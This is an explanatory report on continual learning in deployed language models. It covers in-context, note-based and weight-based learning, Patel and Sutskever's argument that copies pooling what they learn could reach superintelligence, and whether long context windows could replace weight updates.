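# Continual learning in deployed AI systems and whether it could lead to superintelligence

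## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning from experience after its developer has released it. People learn this way throughout their lives, which is a large part of why an employee is more useful in their third year than in their third week. Most AI systems do little of it. Once a company has trained, tested and released a language model, the numbers inside the model do not change, however many conversations it has, until the company replaces it with a new version.

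Researchers have worked on this limit for decades. Some people now think that overcoming it could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They think a model might reach that level if it could learn any job by doing it and ran as many copies whose lessons were combined. Judging that claim requires knowing what "learning" means in it. A deployed system can store a lesson in several places, and the choice of place strongly affects how long the lesson lasts and who benefits from it.

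### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with a number, called a weight, on each connection between them. The weights set how strongly one unit acts on the next, and they hold what the model has learned. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

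The weights start out random. To train them, a developer feeds the network a passage, compares its predictions with the text that really followed, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. A gradient step then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights before the step and θ′ for the weights after it. L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. The small number η sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times. The stages of training differ mostly in where the examples come from and what counts as an error.

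The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes the usual order of the training stages. Developers first pretrain the network by running it through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a person or an automatic check scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Building a leading system from scratch this way now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

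The model is then deployed, which means it does real work for users. The developer loads the same weights onto many machines, and each running copy serves its own stream of requests. Answering a request uses the weights but doesn't change them, because the system computes no loss and takes no gradient step. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, points out that telling the model it did a good job changes nothing in it. A model whose weights stay fixed during deployment is called a frozen model.

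Freezing a deployed model's weights lets one set of weights serve everyone and prevents malicious users from training the model to say vile things. It also ensures that the public gets the same model the testers examined. The developer then improves the model in batches, gathering feedback, training a new version (often by fine-tuning the old one further), testing it and replacing the old version.

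### One correction, four outcomes

Suppose a clerk at a small firm uses an AI assistant to draft invoices. The firm gives public bodies 60 days to pay and everyone else 30. The assistant has no way of knowing this, and it puts 30 days on an invoice to the town council. The clerk corrects it. Will the assistant put 60 days on the next invoice to a public body, such as the county hospital?

That depends on how the system works. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) sorts systems into four kinds by what changes when they adapt.

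A frozen system, in their sense, treats every request as if it were the first. The correction has no effect on anything that follows, and the hospital gets 30 days unless the clerk states the rule again. (Their "frozen" is narrower than "frozen model", which only means that the weights stay fixed. The next two kinds of system also run on frozen models.)

With in-context learning, the software keeps the conversation in the context window, the text the model processes each time it answers. Chat products and most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a file editor) work this way. When the clerk asks for the hospital's invoice, the model's input includes the whole exchange about the council, with the correction, so the model gives 60 days even though its weights haven't changed. Once the clerk closes the session in the evening, the correction is no longer in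 the context window, and the next morning the model gives the council 30 days again.

Storage-based learning lasts beyond a single session. The system writes a note, such as "public bodies: 60 days", to a file or database outside the weights, then retrieves it into the context window in a later session. The weights themselves don't change. This is already an ordinary product feature. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, mentions that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. However, a note helps only if the system retrieves it when it is relevant. If the software fails to connect "county hospital" with a note about public bodies, the note has no effect.

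In parameter-based learning, the correction changes the system itself, usually by updating its weights. The system turns the corrected invoice into a training example and takes some gradient steps on it. If the training works as hoped, the new weights give 60 days a higher probability when the customer looks like a public body, and the system doesn't need a note. But a gradient step doesn't store an explicit rule, so the model might just as easily learn that only this council gets 60 days, or that every customer does.

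| System | Where the lesson sits | Next turn | Next session | A different user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nowhere | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| In-context | Text of the conversation | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Storage-based | Notes or records outside the weights | Kept | Kept, if the lookup finds it | Kept only if the users share the store |
| Parameter-based | Usually the weights | Kept, once the update has run | Kept, if the system saves the new weights | Kept only if the users share the new weights |

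A developer can run both storage-based and parameter-based learning separately for each user or centrally for all of them (Pacchiardi et al.). If the firm's staff share one store of notes, a colleague of the clerk benefits from a correction he never saw, but a mistaken correction would reach him just as easily. If the developer trains one central model on corrections from all its customers, the lesson could spread much further, including to firms where it is wrong because the council should have 30 days.

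A change to the weights can also be temporary. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, with the training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions, whereas a plain text file would have lasted beyond the session. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

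Pacchiardi and colleagues put all of this into one piece of notation. Let z be the internal state of the system after a given turn of a given session: earlier messages, stored notes, weights, whatever the system carries forward. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution

p( · | z, x)

and after each turn an update rule computes a new z from the input, the answer and any feedback. In a frozen system z never moves, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers in March and in December, from the clerk or from a stranger. In the other kinds z moves, and two copies that began identical drift apart as they meet different users. The formula is indifferent to whether the correction sits in a conversation, in a file or in the weights. For someone who wants to know how the system will behave next month, this is a sensible way to look at it.

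One product can also combine these kinds of learning by using a context window, a store of notes and weight updates. Some methods move a lesson from one place to another. For example, if a model relies on a note to produce invoices, a developer can train its weights until it produces the same invoices without the note. *Parameter-based* is also a wide category, which includes changes to how the models inside a system connect with one another. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, calls the division between in-context learning and learning in the weights artificial. Brains also have different learning systems, but those systems overlap in time, and changes in the connections between neurons can last from milliseconds to a lifetime.

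### Which of these deserve the name

All three of the adaptive systems change with experience, but a system can change without learning much. Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, therefore separate a minimal condition from a demanding one. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. That is more or less a yes-or-no matter. It is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it has three marks:

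1. It undergoes such updates constantly.
2. It gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently.
3. It does not lose its existing abilities in the process, which is the failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

An invoicing assistant that saves one note a year barely has the first mark. If it needs four hundred corrections to stop writing "30 days" on invoices, when a good clerk would need one, it is weak on the second. If it learns the firm's payment terms but can no longer add up a column of figures, it fails on the third.

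Subramani and colleagues use "persistent" to mean that a lesson lasts as long as it is useful, which need not be forever. If a task took several months and fit in a single session, lessons kept for that session would count as persistent for that task, even if the system erased them at the end. They also distinguish between two kinds of loss. When a session closes, the system loses the lesson and returns to its earlier state, but its other skills are unaffected. When a weight update damages an old skill, the new lesson has overwritten some of what the system already knew. People also lose skills, and the Transformer article gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus twelve years ago and would fail it today. That kind of forgetting is gradual, while forgetting in neural networks can be sudden.

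Other writers use the term more strictly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes continual learning from memory features and from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the context window. On this view, continual learning requires a change to the model's weights, and an assistant that recalls a user's name is only looking it up. Transformer draws the same distinction, comparing a model with a memory feature to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

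The strict usage has a practical reason. If a harmful or mistaken lesson is stored in a document, somebody can delete the document. If it is stored in the weights, somebody has to find it among billions of numbers that also serve other purposes, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to do that reliably. This is a good reason to always say where a lesson is stored, but a weaker one for denying that the other kinds are learning. An assistant that reads its notes and gets the hospital's invoice right has, for the firm's purposes, learned the rule. We should use evidence, rather than a definition of learning, to decide whether notes could ever hold all the knowledge a profession requires.

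Here, "continual learning" means learning from experience after release, whether in the context window, in stored memory or in the weights. "Weight updates" refers only to learning in the weights.

### Live learning and the next version

Developers already use data from deployment to train later versions of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how continual learning would differ. Today, users would work with a frozen CodeBot for months while the developer collected feedback, then trained, evaluated and released CodeBot v2. With continual learning, there would be no v2, because CodeBot's weights would change each time a user accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion. By its sixth month, CodeBot would be a different model from the one that evaluators had approved.

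Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new versions from their main subject, along with fine-tuning that a user starts by hand, because neither is continuous or automatic. But terminology varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "continual fine-tuning" for the updates that developers make after release.

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short personal post, imagines Anthropic training a new model every month on the records of successful Claude Code sessions. It argues that this would produce very strong coding agents that still could not take over whole jobs. Retraining improves what the post calls the world model, the general knowledge in the weights, but not the world state, the running record of what is happening in a particular job, which exists only in the context window. Next month's assistant might be better at invoices in general and still lack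 the information that the clerk stopped halfway through the hospital's account yesterday. The post offers no experiments, and its argument applies best to retraining that pools everybody's records. A version trained on one firm's records alone would presumably learn a good deal about that firm, but nothing that happened after its latest retraining.

The delay may be shrinking. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, lists the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Another newsletter, *AI #192*, reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, although users could not yet run Carbon. Neither newsletter links these releases to training on user data, and models released a week apart may have been developed in parallel for months. Still, the difference between a developer retraining a system and the system itself learning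 is much smaller when each version lasts a week than when it lasts a year.

A developer could take the trend further than anyone has documented in those cases by collecting each day's corrections, training on them overnight and releasing the updated model in the morning. Users would always be working with a frozen model, so training and deployment would still formally be separate phases. But if the assistant got the council wrong on Monday and the hospital right on Tuesday, the clerk would say that it had learned.

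When retraining is that fast, it differs from live learning only in the step between training and release. People test an ordinary new version and decide whether to issue it before anyone outside depends on it, whereas in live learning the change takes effect before any such check. An overnight cycle could count as either, depending on whether the check before release is a real evaluation that can stop it or an automatic formality. "Periodic retraining" is the better name as long as each version waits for that kind of decision. If experience routinely updates the weights and no one decides whether to release the result, the system is learning continually, even if the developer gives each update a version number.

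## How could learning on the job lead to superintelligence?

An assistant that learns one firm's payment terms gets slightly better at clerical work. This report uses "the deployment argument" for the claim that such learning could lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on combining what many copies of an assistant learn in different jobs. Its clearest statement comes from a conversation between two people who each supplied part of it and who disagree about what follows from it.

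### The interview of November 2025

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote some of the best-known papers in deep learning, worked at Google and OpenAI, and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). On 25 November 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast published host Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

Sutskever begins by criticizing the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he thinks caught on as a reaction to narrow systems, such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. Pretraining then seemed to deliver this generality, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything. In his view, these two ideas set too high a standard, since even a human being wouldn't qualify as an AGI. A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning to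 acquire it.

Sutskever therefore wouldn't define a superintelligence by what it can do on the day of its release. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and rather ignorant, sent out by its makers to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. Sutskever agreed with Patel's restatement that he meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job, whereas AGI is usually defined as a mind that can already do them all. He also agreed when Patel compared the system's arrival to a new worker joining an organisation.

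Patel extended this idea from one learner in one job to copies of a single model working throughout the economy, with each copy learning its own job and the copies then "amalgamating their learnings". Humans can't merge their minds, but software might be able to, and the result would be one model that could do every job. Patel said that such a model would be functionally superintelligent even if nobody improved the underlying software.

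Patel called this Sutskever's explicit vision, but Sutskever had described only learning through deployment and hadn't mentioned merging what the copies learned. When Patel asked whether he expected broad deployment to lead to an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth and said its pace was hard to know.

Later in the interview, Patel argued that a company with the first human-like learner could assign a copy to every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. He expects competition to produce specialists. One company would invest heavily in becoming very good at litigation, another at some other complicated activity, and neither would want to start learning what the other had already learned. Patel replied that this would require several companies to develop a human-like learner at about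 the same time. Sutskever's objection is about what companies would choose to do, so it gives a reason to doubt that a single model will acquire every skill in practice, but no reason to think that such a model is impossible.

### Where the ideas came from

Patel had published the argument nearly six months before the interview, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), which mostly explains why he expected slow progress. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He scored the models five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session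 ended.

Patel illustrated the problem with a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. In his example, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thought users who refine their prompts are in the same position as this teacher.

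He concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. He was optimistic about the longer run because, if models are held back by their inability to learn on the job, fixing that should cause a sudden jump in their value. Copies of a model could also pool what they learned, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

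Patel still held this view in a follow-up that December, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were training specific skills into their models before release. Patel took this as a sign that a human-like learner was not close, since a system that could learn skills on the job would have little need for such training.

David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had proposed a related idea in April 2025. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argued that AI was running out of useful human data and that agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act. An agent would live in one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's models mostly handle short, separate exchanges. It would also learn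 from "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of an action, such as an exam mark or the measured strength of a new material. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

Silver and Sutton, like Patel, believe that experience after training could carry AI past human ability, but they describe an agent that becomes superhuman by discovering things people don't know. Patel's model could become superintelligent by collecting skills that people already have. Silver and Sutton don't discuss copies in different jobs combining their lessons. This difference is important to the last step of the deployment argument.

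### The four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument has four premises:

1. The system can learn any job about as fast as a capable person.
2. Companies can deploy it widely.
3. Developers can combine what its copies learn.
4. The combined abilities amount to superintelligence.

The first premise is the goal Sutskever described, and he guessed that such a learner was 5 to 20 years away. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of the gap that remains. It compared college students with AI agents on games whose rules both had to discover. After an episode with a lower score, the students beat their own record on the next attempt in 33% of cases and the agents in 22%. The agents more often repeated a strategy that was reliable but possibly not the best. They did better than the top students when a game required long sequences of actions or precise calculation. A game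 involves much less learning than a profession, but the result suggests that the agents are weak at changing their approach after a failure, which is a large part of learning a job.

How hard the gap will be to close depends on what kind of gap it is. Patel saw no obvious way to fit human-like learning into current models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply to Patel's essay. His best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. On his account, models are less reliable than people at judging their own work and have lower sample efficiency, meaning that they gain less from each attempt. Both are differences of degree that were already shrinking.

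The second premise is the least controversial. Developers already run many copies of frozen models, and Sutskever expects strong economic pressure to deploy a fast learner unless regulation prevents it. But each copy of a learner may cost more to deploy than a copy of a frozen model, because learning takes computation.

Patel supported the third premise by arguing that a system that learns as well as a human and shares what it learns with other machines should be physically possible, since humans already do the first and computers already pass information to each other. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how to build such a system. Copies can easily share a file of notes, but merging separate changes to their weights is a technical problem.

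If the first three premises hold, one model would have a very large number of skills. The conclusion that this model would be a superintelligence depends on the fourth premise, which Patel gave the least support. His word "functionally" suggests that a system able to do every job would have the effects of a superintelligence, whether or not it could think better than the best people in each field.

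### The other route, through AI research

In the interview, Patel mentioned a second way a fast learner might become superintelligent. It might become as good as the best humans at machine-learning research and use that skill to improve its own learning algorithm. The improved system would be an even better researcher and could improve the algorithm again, a process called recursive self-improvement.

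In the deployment argument, the model improves by accumulating knowledge from all kinds of work, and its learning algorithm can stay the same after release. Recursive self-improvement requires success only in AI research, and it could happen inside a single company before the public had used the system. Evidence that AI can automate AI research therefore doesn't support the deployment argument, and a failure to combine lessons from nurses and lawyers wouldn't rule out recursive self-improvement.

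Learning on the job and automating AI research may be hard to separate in practice, because AI research is itself a job. A model that could learn any job could learn that one, and its developer would have an obvious reason to assign copies to it early. In his reply to Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to speed up AI research first, with human-like learning on the job arriving as one of the results. In his scenario, developers begin with weekly rounds of fine-tuning on new data, some of it from real work, then move to daily rounds, and only later find a more elegant method. Greenblatt also thought that full automation of AI research would probably come before models matched the best human learners. If they are right, the deployment argument might never be tested on its own, because a system would already be improving its successors by the time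 it could learn any job.

### How much experience is a million copies?

The deployment argument relies heavily on the amount of experience that many copies could gather. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. A million copies working at once accumulate a million hours every hour, which equals 12.5 human careers an hour, or 300 a day.

That figure counts hours worked, and it says how much the copies learn only if several assumptions hold. The most important is that an hour of work teaches a copy as much as it teaches a person. Suppose instead that a copy needs *k* hours to learn what a person learns in one, and that *N* copies are split evenly among *J* jobs. The time they need to gain one career's worth of learning in every job is then

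T = 80,000 × *k* × *J* / *N* hours

With a million copies working around the clock, and with illustrative values for *k* and *J*, the formula gives these times:

| Hours a copy needs to learn what a person learns in one | All copies in one job | Copies split among 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| 100 | 8 hours | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 91 years |

Running many copies of a system can make up for slow learning, but only up to a point. A system that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person could still master a thousand jobs within a year. If it learns ten thousand times more slowly, it could master one job in about a month but would need most of a century for all thousand. The first premise therefore matters most for Patel's claim, which is about *every* job.

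The formula also assumes that no two copies learn the same thing. But many thousands of copies drafting invoices would repeatedly discover the 60-day rule for public bodies, and only the first discovery would add anything. The system would soon learn little from common situations but would keep learning from rare ones. A million copies have an advantage with rare cases, since they would meet in a week a type of case that one person might see once in a career.

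Some lessons also come only from following one piece of work to its end. An engineer who sees cracks appear in a bridge she designed eight years earlier learns something that a million engineers working for one hour each would not. Silver and Sutton make the same point about drug development, where even drugs designed with AI need trials that take time, which may act as a natural brake. The arithmetic is therefore more convincing for jobs where the result of an action is visible within minutes than for jobs where people learn from results that take much longer to appear.

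The last assumption is that learning takes little computation. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many, to train a single model. If a model could learn as much from each example as the best humans do, using no more computation than a brain, existing hardware would be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. Greenblatt concluded that models will either keep learning less from each example than people do, or match people only by using more computation on each one. In the second case, a company might be able to afford a million copies that work but far fewer that also learn.

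### Is mastery of every job superintelligence?

Suppose these difficulties turn out to be manageable and one model learns to do every existing job as well as a capable person. It would have a wider range of skills than any human has ever had, but it would still fall short of superintelligence if it did not surpass the best person in any of those jobs. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability.

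Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three forms such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and is especially good at tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

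Deployment doesn't make a model faster, so the argument doesn't lead to speed superintelligence. It fits collective superintelligence best, since many copies do different work and contribute to one result. But large companies already work like this. *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. A corporation still can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people it employs, and the article says corporations don't have quality superintelligence either. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing human group. The whole economy already contains every job, so a model that can do every job must gain something from having all those skills in one place to count as a collective superintelligence.

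One possible gain is better communication. *Superintelligence 5* points out that passing information among members creates overhead for collectives, and that companies and governments often react more slowly than the people in them. A model that combined what was learned on different jobs would avoid much of this overhead.

Suppose one copy of the model works at the clerk's firm and learns that the council always pays late. Another copy, in the council's accounts office, learns that invoices without an order number wait until the end of the month. Neither office has both facts. A model that had learned both jobs could work out why the firm's payments were late and add the order number to its invoices. The clerk could have found this out by telephone, but only if she knew whom to call and what to ask.

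The case for discovery through breadth extends this from offices to the sciences. A problem in one field may have a solution in another whose specialists have never heard of the problem. With 1,000 fields there are 499,500 pairs, and human experts can explore only a small share of them because few people master even two fields. A model that had worked in all of them could examine every pair. It would also have unpublished knowledge, such as which laboratory methods fail and what practitioners do instead. If many important discoveries depend on combining two fields, breadth would produce results that no specialist could reach, and the fourth premise would look much stronger.

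There are good reasons to doubt that breadth is enough. In 2025, Silver and Sutton observed that a single language model could already write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illness and summarise legal documents, but they still thought that imitating humans was unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Practical experience would teach such models a great deal more, but they might fail to connect what they learned. Sutskever says that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. A model that learned a thousand jobs could end up competent in each but unable to use what it learned in one to solve a problem in another.

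An AI that learns existing jobs also learns the mistaken ideas those jobs rely on. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. By the same reasoning, a model that had mastered every trade and profession of 1725 would have been the most capable worker of its time but would not have known quantum mechanics. To discover it, the model would have had to run experiments and revise its ideas when the results contradicted them.

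The best reply to the objection is that some existing jobs consist of running experiments, so mastering every job would include learning to make discoveries. If the model can learn to be a research scientist, a company could run a hundred thousand competent scientists. How much they would discover is uncertain, because evidence from human science conflicts on what happens when the number of researchers grows.

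In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He had counted advances in four published lists, but his number of scientists was a rough guess and he hadn't published the analysis. He attributed the fall to how science is organised, because scientists can read only a small part of what their colleagues produce and so most new work has no effect. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought that the easy discoveries had run out. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and earned a Nobel Prize, while a publishable one several years later required a clean stack of several layers with wires in exact positions.

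These explanations have opposite consequences for a model that combines its copies' lessons. If Goetz is right, such a model could remove the main obstacle to scientific progress, because each copy could use everything the others found. But if the easy discoveries are gone, the copies would face the same increasingly difficult experiments as human scientists, and adding more copies would help less and less. The commenters didn't settle which explanation is right, and one noted that several fit the same facts.

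Combining lessons could also make the copies less useful as a research community. Sutskever doubted that many literal copies of himself would add much, because research benefits from people who think differently. In the deployment argument, the copies become different by doing different jobs, but combining their lessons makes them alike again. The combined model would keep the varied knowledge but might lose the disagreements, including those in which an unpopular view was correct.

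Besides broadening a model's skills, deployment could raise it above human experts by giving it far more experience in a single job than anyone has had. After some months, a model that reads medical scans might have seen more cases than all the radiologists in a country. Whether this would make it better than the best of them depends on the feedback it gets. Silver and Sutton argue that when people judge an agent's actions in advance, it can't discover strategies that those people don't appreciate. A model that learns to write the report its supervisor would approve is limited by the supervisor's judgment, but if it finds out which patients turned out to have cancer, it could learn to see signs that every radiologist has missed.

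This kind of progress has already occurred in formal domains. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. For each system, a checker or a set of rules clearly determined whether an attempt succeeded. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems like these did not move from closed problems to open-ended ones, but they believe that newer agents can.

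The deployment argument is therefore strongest for work in which actions soon produce clear results. In such work, a model could gain depth as well as breadth, and could plausibly surpass the best humans. In work where people mostly judge one another's output, or where results take decades, the same process would more probably make a model competent in every field without surpassing the best humans. Superintelligence requires surpassing them in *nearly all* intellectual work, so the fourth premise depends on how much of that work produces clear results quickly.

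Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a very broad system of merely competent workers might design a qualitatively smarter successor. But it would do so through AI research, so the decisive step would be recursive self-improvement, which Patel's argument was meant not to require.

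## Can a model learn a job without changing its weights?

The deployment argument starts with a system that can learn any job. Models with frozen weights already learn a good deal about a job during a session, and they can save notes for the next one. If that were enough to master a profession, developers could achieve continual learning without updating the weights. One of the main disputes in the field is therefore how much of a job a model can learn using only its context window and stored notes.

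### What the context window holds

At each step an agent takes, software assembles one long text and runs the model on it. The text usually starts with the developer's instructions and any standing notes, followed by the user's request, then the agent's earlier actions and the output of its tools, such as a file's contents or an error message. The model can't use a fact about the county hospital unless that fact is in this text or in the weights.

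The model draws on the text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens can match against, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. For the current token it also computes a query, *q*. It compares the query with each key *k*ᵢ, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values *v*ᵢ in those proportions:

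output = Σ *a*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. When the assistant writes the due date on the hospital's invoice, a good model gives a large share of its attention to the passage where the clerk corrected the council's invoice, and "60" becomes the likely next token. The whole passage remains available to the model, which helps explain how it can pick up a rule from a single correction.

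This exactness takes a lot of memory and computation. The software stores all the keys and values in a key-value cache (KV cache), which grows with every token. Reading a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer, so a text ten times as long needs ten times the memory and a hundred times the comparisons. More efficient substitutes for attention use a constant amount of computation per token, but according to NVIDIA they become much less effective in long contexts because they lose information that would have helped the model predict what comes next. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) reports that most methods for shrinking the cache also reduce quality.

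### Summaries, notes and skill files

When a session outgrows the context window, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. A summary of a day's invoicing might record that the clerk corrected the payment terms for public bodies but leave out the number of days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model search earlier messages and tool outputs for details its notes missed, such as a requirement or a test result. The detail is then still available, but the model may fail to search for it.

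Other designs keep lessons for later tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. With a notepad, the model rewrites its notes at every turn, and the software places them at the start of the next step. Mem0, a memory system, automatically extracts short memories and fetches the ten most relevant ones for each step. Retrieval systems commonly find relevant notes by converting notes and requests into lists of numbers and picking the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. ACE maintains a playbook, a list of advice that it revises after each task. A skill file is similar, but it holds instructions for one type of task, and the agent loads it only for those tasks.

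Each of these steps can go wrong. Whoever writes a note has to guess what will matter later, and a note like "public bodies: 60 days" leaves out the clerk's doubts about whether a state-owned bank counts. The search may then miss the note, or the model may have it in its context window and still apply it to the wrong customer.

Agents can store more than prose in memory. In a sales-forecasting task that Asawa and colleagues built, agents could save code and trained statistical models for later use. An agent that fits growth rates to three years of sales and saves the result has learned from data in a fairly strong sense, although the language model's weights have not changed.

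### Six months in one window

Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) sets out the optimistic case before arguing against it. People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become a net benefit to the firm. If the experience from those six months fit in the context window, the model could consult all of it at once and nobody would need to update its weights. Inefficient learning during training wouldn't matter much, since the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. How well a model learns *within* a session would matter more, and that has been improving.

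A rough calculation makes it more plausible that a model could hold six months of job experience in its context window. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. An employee who hears, reads and writes 9,000 words an hour, roughly the pace of continuous speech, would take in or produce 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. Some models already accept a million tokens, but with ordinary attention, a window 12 times as long requires 144 times as many comparisons between tokens. The estimate also leaves out everything the employee saw apart from text, and Patel notes that video fills a context window far faster than text does.

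The context could also become denser. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that models could spend idle time connecting new information with what they already have, and that a learned KV cache might hold tacit knowledge, which people have trouble putting into words. Hazy Research has built similar caches, called cartridges. A developer uses gradient descent to train a small set of keys and values until they can stand in for a much longer text. The model's weights don't change, and the software can load or remove a cartridge like a file.

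### Why a longer window may not be enough

Patel replies that a cache can't keep growing as a system learns from more users. This objection is much stronger against a system that learns from everybody than against an assistant in one office. At the rate assumed above, a million copies would produce 12 billion tokens an hour, which no foreseeable context window could hold. So even if a long context let one copy learn one job, it would not combine the copies' lessons. A shared, searchable store could hold those lessons, but retrieval is then the weak point. Suppose one note records that the council delays invoices without an order number, and another records that the firm's invoices have none. The model benefits only if the software fetches both, which it may not if nobody suspects they are connected.

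His other objection is that human learning involves compression, which helps people generalise. Someone who remembers 400 separate invoices is less prepared for a new customer than someone who has reduced them to a rule. Training pushes a network to compress because its weights can't hold every example separately, whereas a large enough context window can. A model can write the rule down itself, and much of what office workers learn from experience could probably go into notes this way. It is harder to see how notes would convey a radiologist's ability to spot a suspicious shadow. *Why we need continual learning*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accepts that context is enough when the answer, or pieces of it, already exist somewhere. It names tacit knowledge, real discovery and contests with an adversary as cases that may require new weights.

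A long context window is also no use if the model handles it badly. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more fundamental objection. A learner that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, after seeing data *D*, of

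P(*h* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*)

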